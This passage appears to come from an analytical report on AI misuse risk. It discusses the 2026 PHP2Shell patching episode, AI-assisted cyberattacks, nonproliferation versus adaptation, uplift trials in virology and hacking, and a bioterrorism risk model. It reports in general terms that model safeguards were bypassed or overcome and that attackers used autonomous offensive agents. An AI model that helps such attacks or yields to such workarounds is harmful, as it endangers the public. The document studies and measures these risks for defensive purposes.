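Preparedness might also discourage attacks. Owens notes that RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, and *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) also suggests that a rapid response may deter biological attacks. A government that wants to cripple an enemy has less reason to release a disease that the enemy can contain. But the ideological groups that RAND considers hard to deter may still attack, and against them preparedness helps only by reducing the number of victims.

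### Patching and the PHP flaws of October 2026

A software *patch* is an update that removes a flaw. Someone finds the flaw and reports it, programmers write a fix, and the owners of affected computers install it. An attack that depends on the flaw then fails on every updated computer.

How well patching protects a company depends on whether it installs fixes faster than attackers can write a working attack. If the company takes 30 days and the attackers take 60, the company is safe from that attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the company is exposed for 25 days. To be safe again, it would have to install fixes six times as fast.

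In October 2026, website owners had to quickly update PHP, the programming language that about 70% of websites run on. Two flaws in it, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, researchers working with an OpenAI model had turned a two-year-old bug into working attacks in two weeks. The researchers kept the details secret while PHP's programmers prepared a fix. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects accounts from the companies that monitored what followed.

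| Date | Event | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| October 17 | Someone tries the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers | Amazon |
| October 21, from 02:00 UTC | Attack code circulates, and more attempts follow | Amazon |
| October 21, 14:00 UTC | Scheduled release of the fixes | PHP team |
| By October 22 | A large hosting company has updated its whole network | DreamHost |
| October 25 | Researchers find signs of a campaign that took over 25 servers | Dream Research |

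*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI emphasised that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. This head start was a benefit, but it ended before the fix was released. Amazon doesn't know how the first attacker learned of the flaws, or whether the early attempts would have worked on real systems. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) adds that mass activity began shortly after the fix was released and that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. A fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaws.

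The damage so far has been small for such a widespread flaw. The security company Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts, and Dream Research's 25 servers are a tiny share of the machines that run PHP, though some were in an environment linked to the US government. Tsai reports a possible explanation from the computer scientist Steve Bagley that doesn't depend on patches. The attack has to reach the same slot on a server several times in a row, and on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. If he is right, many unpatched sites escaped because the attack was unreliable, and the next serious flaw may be easier to use.

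Patching takes a lot of work even without an emergency. In November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, had told organisations to prepare for this "patch wave", according to The Record. Updates can also break things. Some outages in the US seem to have come partly from the rush to patch flaws found with AI (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

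### The attacks that good practice would have stopped

In November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used *agentic offensive frameworks*, software that lets an AI system search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human direction. They combined these tools, which security testers had built to check defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models.

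Johnson gives an example from CrowdStrike, a security company. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without saying how. Ninety minutes later the model had found and exploited a flaw in how a website handled database queries. Programmers have known for decades how to avoid this kind of flaw.

The NCSC's officials concluded that established good practice could prevent "nearly everything" the agency had seen. None of the weaknesses was new. The attacks also left many traces, because the agents tried every possible entrance. However, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency warned future tools may be stealthier.

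This is strong evidence that AI has not made ordinary defences obsolete, but weaker evidence that they will stop most attacks in future. The agency looked at attacks that people had noticed and reported, which are less likely to include quiet intrusions through unknown flaws. The finding is also about what good practice *could* prevent, and the victims had not followed all of the advice available to them. If 95% of attacks are preventable but only half of organisations take the precautions, and attackers choose their targets at random, about half of the attacks still succeed. An attacker whose software can try every organisation with little effort would find most of the half without precautions.

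Other precautions limit the damage once an intruder is inside. *Network segmentation* divides a network into parts with barriers between them. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and loses $1,000 for each one an intruder damages. An intruder who can reach them all can do $10 million of damage. If the company divides the network into 20 equal parts and the barriers hold, one break-in can cost at most $500,000. This limit no longer applies if the intruder steals an administrator's password that works in every part.

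Backups protect against the loss of data but not against its theft. A company with a recent copy can restore files that criminals have locked for ransom, usually with some days of disruption, but the criminals still have any data they copied. At least one backup has to be unreachable from the main network, or an intruder can delete the backups along with the original files.

The NCSC also recommends *zero trust*, in which a system checks the user and device on every request, even from inside the network. This makes some break-ins fail and limits the damage from others by reducing how far an intruder gets with one stolen password.

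### The same defence against every model

Patching a software flaw stops attackers from exploiting it, whether they use Claude, a downloaded model or no AI at all. A DNA supplier can refuse to provide a dangerous sequence without knowing what software designed it. These defences restrict things the attacker needs outside the model, such as genetic material or a way into a server, so they don't require anyone to control the model. That is a large advantage when the model's weights are public. Johnson quotes Eric Loui of CrowdStrike saying that the safeguards of older open models "are easy to overcome".

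An outside defence works regardless of which model the attacker used, but a more capable model can still weaken it. Such a model may design a sequence that the screening software misses or find a flaw that nobody has patched. Defenders therefore have to keep improving these defences as AI improves.

The main drawback of these defences is that AI developers cannot put most of them in place themselves. In the PHP case, an AI company could help find the flaws, but PHP's programmers had to write the fix and many server owners had to install it. Nor can an AI company order a hospital to store masks or a DNA supplier to check its customers. RAND's analysts think the hardest of their nine defences would take more than four years to build, and that several would be weaker if the US acted alone.

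The people who pay for a defence often get little of the benefit. A DNA supplier that screens carefully pays for the checks and may lose orders to a cheaper rival, while the benefit goes to everyone who would otherwise have caught a disease made with its DNA. Companies have a stronger reason to protect their own computers, but according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed. Regulation or public money can correct this, though both take time.

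AI companies can still contribute. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists "societal readiness", the use of AI to strengthen society's defences, among its measures against misuse, and gives faster patching of critical infrastructure as an example. A company can speed up patching by giving defenders a capable model before releasing it to the public. This gives defenders a head start, but someone still has to install the fixes.

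### Stopping the spread or preparing for it

People who agree about the danger differ on how much to rely on these defences. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for *nonproliferation*, which means keeping AI that could be used for catastrophic attacks away from malicious actors. Toner identifies three parts of their plan: governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect the weights of dangerous models, and safeguards would make the models less helpful to attackers. All three make misuse less likely.

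Toner accepts that more capable AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that even one could be catastrophic. But she disputes that anyone can keep a dangerous ability scarce indefinitely. The best model costs more to train every year, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. If an ability costs $100 million to reproduce at first and the cost falls by 90% each year, it will cost $100,000 after three years. A regulator that could once watch a handful of companies would then have to watch anyone with that much money, and would need far more intrusive powers.

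Toner writes that AI that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion.

Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner supports limited measures to lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the release of open models, and she also supports better forecasts so that preparation starts earlier. She thinks the time should be used to build resilience, including through better disease monitoring and security training for the operators of critical infrastructure.

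In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Their framework includes measures that avoid harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For a cyberattack, these could be a credible threat of prosecution, a patch and a backup. Only the backup limits damage once the intruder is in, so adaptation is broader than damage limitation. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models.

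The best argument for nonproliferation is that the buffer may be too short to build defences. If a dangerous ability becomes widely available after two years and the defence against it takes four, society is exposed for two years. Controls that delay the spread by one year would halve that period. The gap may widen in biology, where Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI assistance for attackers could improve as fast as computing does, while factories and protective equipment cannot. Even a one-year delay could be very valuable where a single attack could kill millions.

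Toner can accept most of this. She concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly, and her own plan includes delay. She adds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two, which is close to her own view. They still disagree about whether to build a permanent system of control. The calculation above supports a delay only if people use it to build the defence, because otherwise the same period of exposure just comes later.

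Some people argue that the companies with the best models can always defend everyone else against attackers with weaker ones. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. But David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* likewise argues that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a stranger's server, but a defender's agent that crashes its own hospital's server has caused the harm it was meant to prevent.

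Many attackers in autumn 2026 used cheap open models, which a company cannot block by banning accounts, and known precautions would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. Both facts support Toner's argument. But the attacks also support her critics, because organisations had wasted part of the buffer. The NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without current security fixes. Despite this warning, many organisations still left old weaknesses open, so time gained through nonproliferation will not necessarily lead to preparation.

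For ordinary cyberattacks, Toner has the stronger argument. Attackers already have capable models, the precautions exist, and a company can take many of them within weeks. Restricting access is still worthwhile for models that can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, since defenders need time to find and fix those flaws first. The case for restriction is stronger in biology, where some defences take years to build and one failure could do far more harm. But each year of delay is more useful if governments use it to close the gaps in DNA screening and build the capacity to detect and treat new diseases.

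## What uplift experiments have measured

How urgently society needs these defences depends partly on how much AI already helps attackers. Researchers measure that help with *uplift trials*, in which they randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Random assignment should make the groups similar in skill and motivation, so a large enough difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

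Uplift trials usually measure a success rate, which helps estimate P, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Most trials test only some of the steps in an attack, so they seldom cover all of P. A model that doubled the chance of a workable plan would double P, but a trial of the laboratory work alone would not measure this effect. Trials provide little evidence about N, the number of attempts, because the researchers recruit the participants. Most also provide no evidence about h, the harm of a successful attack, because every success counts equally, however much damage a real attacker could do with it.

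RAND and OpenAI ran trials in 2023 and 2024 in which people worked on written plans and questions, and neither found a statistically significant effect. The models they tested are long out of date. Trials in a real laboratory were rare before 2026, and most were very small or short.

### The Active Site trial

The largest public laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were novices, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The AI group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The control group of 76 had only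 the internet.

All participants took a four-hour class on using AI before learning which group they were in. They then worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The core workflow consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

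Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If everyone had a 6% chance of finishing, a group this size would usually have one to nine finishers. Had two more people finished with AI and two fewer without it, the rates would have been 7.8% and 3.9%, and AI would have seemed to double the chance of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise warns that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

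The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the team had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 300 people in each group.

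To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the three core tasks and two others in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it makes better use of the data. It suggests that the benefit was modest and that an increase of more than 2.6-fold is unlikely for those models and users.

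The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them and fell behind only on the last step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries through to later steps.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 6% of the time. The AI group's success rate was only 1.25 times the control group's. But because more than half of the control group succeeded, that ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. On a fairly easy task, AI can therefore help substantially even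 if the ratio is small.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped.

A real attacker could do better than these novices by taking longer than eight weeks or learning to use the models well. For instance, four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and let people attempt the tasks separately. An attacker would have to arrange all of this alone. These advantages clearly inflated both groups' success rates, but their effect on the ratio between the rates is less clear.

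### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median forecast of the share completing the core workflow | Internet only | With AI |
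|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. The virologists were furthest from the actual rates, perhaps because the work is so routine for them that they underestimated how hard it is for a beginner. But their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. The virologists' figure is close to the pooled model's estimate for the core workflow, a 1.32-fold increase with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Laboratory expertise could therefore help in judging how much difference advice makes, even if it may not help much in guessing how many novices will succeed.

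The results changed forecasters' views slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. They now expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

### Poor advice or unpractised hands

Mid-2025 models did very well on written virology tests but had only a weak effect in the laboratory. One popular explanation was that novices lack *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. If that is what stops them, a model that gives better answers will not help them much.

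*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested this explanation with the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focused on DNA assembly, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a stock and a suitable way to join them before doing any work by hand. A good enough model should be able to make those choices.

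In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but only 12 ended up with the correct product. The notebooks showed that many had requested several extra pieces and then used the wrong ones, whereas the original numbers had made it look as though most had failed at the laboratory bench.

| Stage of the DNA task | Participants with AI |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
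| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Made the correct product | 12 |

Only 29 people used a workable design and so could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate in the lab may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable design and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have made the product, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, since people who choose a workable design may also be more careful in the lab.

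Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The 2025 models were also much worse at answering poorly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. The 7% forecast for a 2026 trial predates this analysis and now looks rather low.

The reanalysis weakens the view that hands-on skill was the main barrier, but it does not show that the barrier is gone, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The 41% success rate is also only for people with AI, and measuring uplift would require comparing it with the rate for people without AI. A model that gives better advice in a test might not improve results for a novice who misreads the advice or contaminates the sample. Only another laboratory trial with current models could settle this.

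Part of the disagreement arises because people use "tacit knowledge" to mean very different skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills, so a novice's inexperience offers little protection against misuse.

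More than half of the Active Site control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model, which supports the point Jia and colleagues make about basic skills. But AI can add less to a skill that people can learn from online videos. Their argument is therefore a better reason to worry about novices in general than to expect a large increase in danger from AI. A much better model could make more difference by providing expert judgement, which novices have few other ways to get.

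### Novices at a computer

AI has helped novices far more with tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight sets of biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

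The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that the multiplier should be read alongside the baseline. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong. The comparison with experts is also less striking than it sounds, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was fairly small. Ten people from non-technical backgrounds did many written tasks, and 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one coding task each. The ten alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order instead of being randomly assigned to one or the other.

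These results are consistent with the Active Site trial, because a model's uplift depends on what novices can already do without it. Suppose a project has a planning stage and a laboratory stage. Without AI, 15% of novices produce a workable plan and 10% of those succeed in the laboratory, so 1.5% succeed overall. If AI raises the first figure to 60% and leaves the second unchanged, 6% succeed, a fourfold uplift. But if 60% could already produce a workable plan using the internet, even perfect planning advice could raise overall success only from 6% to 10%, less than a twofold uplift.

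The UK AI Security Institute also reports a large effect on written work. In its trial, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are different from probabilities. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, their odds would be 0.25 (one to four). Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.2, or a 54% chance, which is 2.7 times the original 20%.

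Transformer adds that the institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. That is worrying, but without a comparison group it isn't evidence of uplift, because the novices might have succeeded without AI, as five Active Site participants did on a difficult workflow.

In many of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone scored higher than novices using them. The novices often lowered the score, for example by overruling a correct answer or asking the wrong question. A trial that measures a person using a model may therefore underestimate what an attacker can get by handing the model the whole task, at least when the task requires no physical work. Nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

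### Biologists with doctorates

Few trials involve people with scientific training, although these people are more likely than novices to cause unusually great harm. Anthropic ran two such trials on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, and described them in the model's system card, the document where a developer reports its safety tests.

In the first trial, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet.

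Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and even the best had two critical failures. If success means a protocol that works as written, the success rate was zero with or without AI. But a team that tested its protocol in a laboratory could find and correct some of the mistakes, so starting with four failures instead of six or seven might save months. Counting failures therefore measures progress that a pass-or-fail result would miss.

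The groups were too small for a reliable ranking of the models. People who used Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people who used the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The extra day might explain the difference, but so might chance.

The second trial is one of the few that bear on h, because it looked at how large the harm would be as well as whether a plan would work. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan for a catastrophic biological agent, and outside experts graded the plans. They judged no plan both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. This is mildly reassuring, but ten people are too few to rule out a real danger. If each had a one in four chance of producing such a plan, all ten would fail about 6% of the time.

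The system card also reports that experts could consistently construct largely feasible catastrophic scenarios. So the trial suggests that Mythos Preview could not raise an ordinary biologist to the level of those experts, but it gives no reassurance about what the experts could do. An expert who already has a feasible plan might use a model to save time or to make the plan more harmful.

Anthropic separately asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help from zero to four. The median was two, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a three, and nobody gave it a four. A four would have meant the model offered rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. Anthropic would have treated fours from at least a third of the experts as a meaningful sign that the model might have crossed its threshold for novel weapons.

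Models have improved since then. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as able to help people make known weapons but not novel ones. The company reasons that the model still has weaknesses that limit how well it can replace scarce experts. This judgement may be right, but it is much harder to check than a count of how many people finished a laboratory task.

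### Cyberattacks

Cyber trials are easier to run because participants can attack practice systems without hurting anyone. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The participants attempted three complete attacks of varying difficulty, and half of them could use leading models from 2025.

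AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed an attack. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks, like the Active Site workflow, could reveal little about uplift. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that difference might be due to chance.

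AI helped novices most at the start. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every step. If so, AI could raise N as well as P, because some people who would otherwise have abandoned the idea of an attack might go ahead. The trial could not measure this effect directly, because all its participants had agreed to take part.

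Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured models with their safeguards on, whereas Active Site had switched the classifiers off. Neither design measures how much the safeguards reduce uplift. Researchers could measure this by comparing a group without AI, a group with a protected model and a group with an unprotected model. If 10% of the first group succeeded, 15% of the second and 30% of the third, the safeguards would have removed three-quarters of the uplift.

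These cyber results are already dated, because the experiments used models from 2025 and people did much of the work themselves. By autumn 2026, attackers were giving AI agents a target and letting them find a way in. When the agent does nearly everything, testing the model alone on realistic targets may be more informative than testing how well a novice uses it.

### Deciding whether a limit is needed

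Uplift trials are most useful to a developer that has to decide whether to limit a model's help to novices. The Active Site result was consistent with a wide range of ratios, but it narrowed the absolute difference more. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that a rise of more than about seven percentage points in success on the core workflow is unlikely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and had a researcher help run the trial, gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not raise novices' success by that much under the trial's conditions. Whether a rise of a few points would be acceptable depends on how many people try and how much harm each success does.

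The same evidence cannot show that a later model is safe. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its trial, and the reanalysis gives specific reasons to expect 2026 models to give better advice. The trial cost $1.9 million, and setting it up took four people more than a year. METR proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. That could work for a hosted model, whose developer can tighten the safeguards when a trial reveals a problem, but not for a model with open weights. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since good classifiers can take months to develop.

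If the AI group does poorly in a trial, that does not show that the worst outcome is limited, because trials are poor at detecting rare events. If one person in 1,000 could use a model to do something exceptionally dangerous, researchers would need about 3,000 participants for a 95% chance of including even one. Researchers also can't recruit large numbers of the specialists who matter most, because there are so few, and no ethical trial would let them finish a weapon. The tests that come closest, such as Anthropic's graded plans, depend on experts' opinions about things that nobody has built.

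Even a perfect uplift trial would measure only how much AI adds to people's ability to cause harm, not how much harm experts could do without it. To limit the damage from an expert's attack, a government needs safeguards that work after the attack succeeds, and no uplift trial tests those.

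## From uplift to expected harm

An uplift trial measures only one of the factors that determine how many deaths to expect. A *risk model* combines that measurement with estimates of the other factors, such as how many people would want to make a virus, whether anyone would stop them, and whether the virus would spread. Comparing the factors with and without AI shows which one accounts for most of the added harm, and therefore which one a safeguard has to change.

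### Lone attackers and engineered viruses

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built such a model for GovAI, a research organisation. It covers individuals or groups of up to five people who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The model defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills at least 10,000 people.

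The model compares a baseline with two scenarios in which AI has no added safeguards. In the *coaching* scenario, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. In the *virus discovery* scenario, a team of experts also produces a design for a new virus that most of the judges consider comparable to COVID-19.

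There are six parameters. Where a cell in the table has three values, they are for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in STEM, and others who could afford the equipment.

| Parameter | Baseline | Coaching | Coaching and virus discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Same | Same |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% | As for coaching |
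| Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 67% / 26% / 26% | Same | Same |
| People per million who would try in a year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 | As for coaching |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |

(Righetti's tables label the third row as the share of people whom someone would catch or stop. But the text defines the parameter as a success rate, and the totals fit that reading better.)

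| Scenario | Yearly chance of an epidemic (90% range) | Expected deaths a year (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| Coaching | about 1% (0.15% to 13%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Coaching and virus discovery | 1.3% (0.17% to 15%) | 50,000 (3,000 to 984,000) |

An expected toll of 14,000 deaths a year is a long-run average. In about 99 years out of 100 there would be no such epidemic, and in the remaining year an epidemic might kill a million people or more.

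Laboratory skill accounts for most of the increase from the baseline to coaching. Multiplying the central values in the table shows that the higher laboratory success rates alone would make an epidemic about four times as likely. Righetti also assumes that people are more willing to try something they expect to work, and so doubles the number of attempts by people without PhDs. That multiplies the chance by about another 1.7, for a sevenfold increase in all. Some reviewers of the model thought this assumption about attempts was too speculative.

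The planning help has no visible effect on the numbers, because success outside the laboratory stays the same. In the baseline, the few graduates who can make a virus are unusually able and determined. AI would add many people who are less able to this group, and Righetti assumes the planning help roughly makes up for their shortcomings.

Coaching also changes who the likely attackers are. By the same arithmetic, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline chance of an epidemic. With coaching, they account for only a fifth, and science graduates account for 60%. A safeguard that denied AI help to everyone except the PhDs would therefore cut the chance with coaching by about 75%.

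The evidence for these parameters is uneven. There is good data on how many people hold degrees and how many die in natural epidemics, but not on how many people want to cause an epidemic. Experts are also split over whether any known virus design would spread well enough.

How long attackers will persist is also uncertain, and developers need to estimate it when they rely on safeguards that slow attackers down. Righetti estimates that the number of people still trying halves each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would last three months and 8% a year. These figures come mainly from terrorist case studies and forecasts, with data on diets and gym memberships as a rough check. If they are right, AI can substantially raise the overall success rate only by helping people who would otherwise quit within a few months.

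The coaching scenario describes a possible future model. The Active Site trial, which used a related laboratory task, suggests that mid-2025 models fell short of a ten-point gain.

### Why the printed figures do not multiply

Multiplying a baseline chance of 0.15% by a toll of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti's result is 2,000. The most likely explanation is that the figures mix two kinds of average. The results are medians, the middle values of many simulations, whereas the 2.5 million looks like a mean, which a few very large epidemics pull upwards.

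The published ranges support this explanation. Righetti gives a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths per epidemic in the baseline and uses a lognormal distribution, which is skewed. That distribution has a mean of about 2.7 million but a median of 1 million. In the virus discovery scenario, the upper end of the range rises to 100 million, which raises the median to about 3.2 million. Multiplying these medians by the printed chances gives 1,500, 10,500 and 41,000 expected deaths. These totals are 18% to 25% below the printed results, but the ratios between the scenarios are close to the printed ones.

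Ratios are also safer to use than the absolute figures, which are medians and so understate the long-run average. If the expected deaths also follow a lognormal distribution, their means are four to five times the reported medians in all three scenarios. A government that plans for average losses should therefore treat 14,000 as a low figure, but it can still rely on the estimate that coaching multiplies expected deaths by about seven.

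Virus discovery raises both the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths in each epidemic. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 1.05% to 1.3%, a factor of about 1.2, while expected deaths rise by a factor of about 3.6, so deaths per epidemic must roughly triple. Virus discovery therefore adds harm mainly by making epidemics more severe, whereas coaching does so almost entirely by making them more likely.

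### Getting back to the baseline

The top event in this model is the epidemic, so DNA screening counts here as reducing likelihood and vaccines as reducing severity.

Reducing expected deaths from 14,000 back to 2,000 requires an 86% cut, which can come from making epidemics rarer or making each one less deadly. Going from 50,000 back to 2,000 requires a 96% cut. Two independent cuts of 80%, one to the likelihood of an epidemic and one to the deaths per epidemic, would be enough, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

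| Starting point | Cut | Chance of an epidemic in ten years, afterwards | Deaths per epidemic afterwards, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 86% off likelihood | 1.5% | Same |
| 14,000 | 86% off deaths per epidemic | 10% | One-seventh |
| 50,000 | 96% off likelihood | 0.5% | About three times |
| 50,000 | 96% off deaths per epidemic | 12% | About one-ninth |
| 50,000 | 80% off each | 2.6% | About three-fifths |

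Every row ends at 2,000 expected deaths a year, but the likelihood and size of an outbreak differ greatly between rows. If safeguards cut only deaths per epidemic, a country still has a real chance of an outbreak in any decade, though the outbreak would be much smaller. Cutting only likelihood makes an outbreak very unlikely, but after virus discovery, any that did occur would be about three times as deadly as in the baseline.

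The 96% cut to likelihood is especially demanding because it would have to bring the yearly chance down to about 0.05%, a third of the baseline level. If designs for deadlier viruses were already circulating, blocking the AI coach would not be enough, because some PhDs could use the designs without it. Stopping models from finding such viruses would be more direct and, on Righetti's figures, would bring expected deaths back down from 50,000 to 14,000, a 72% cut.

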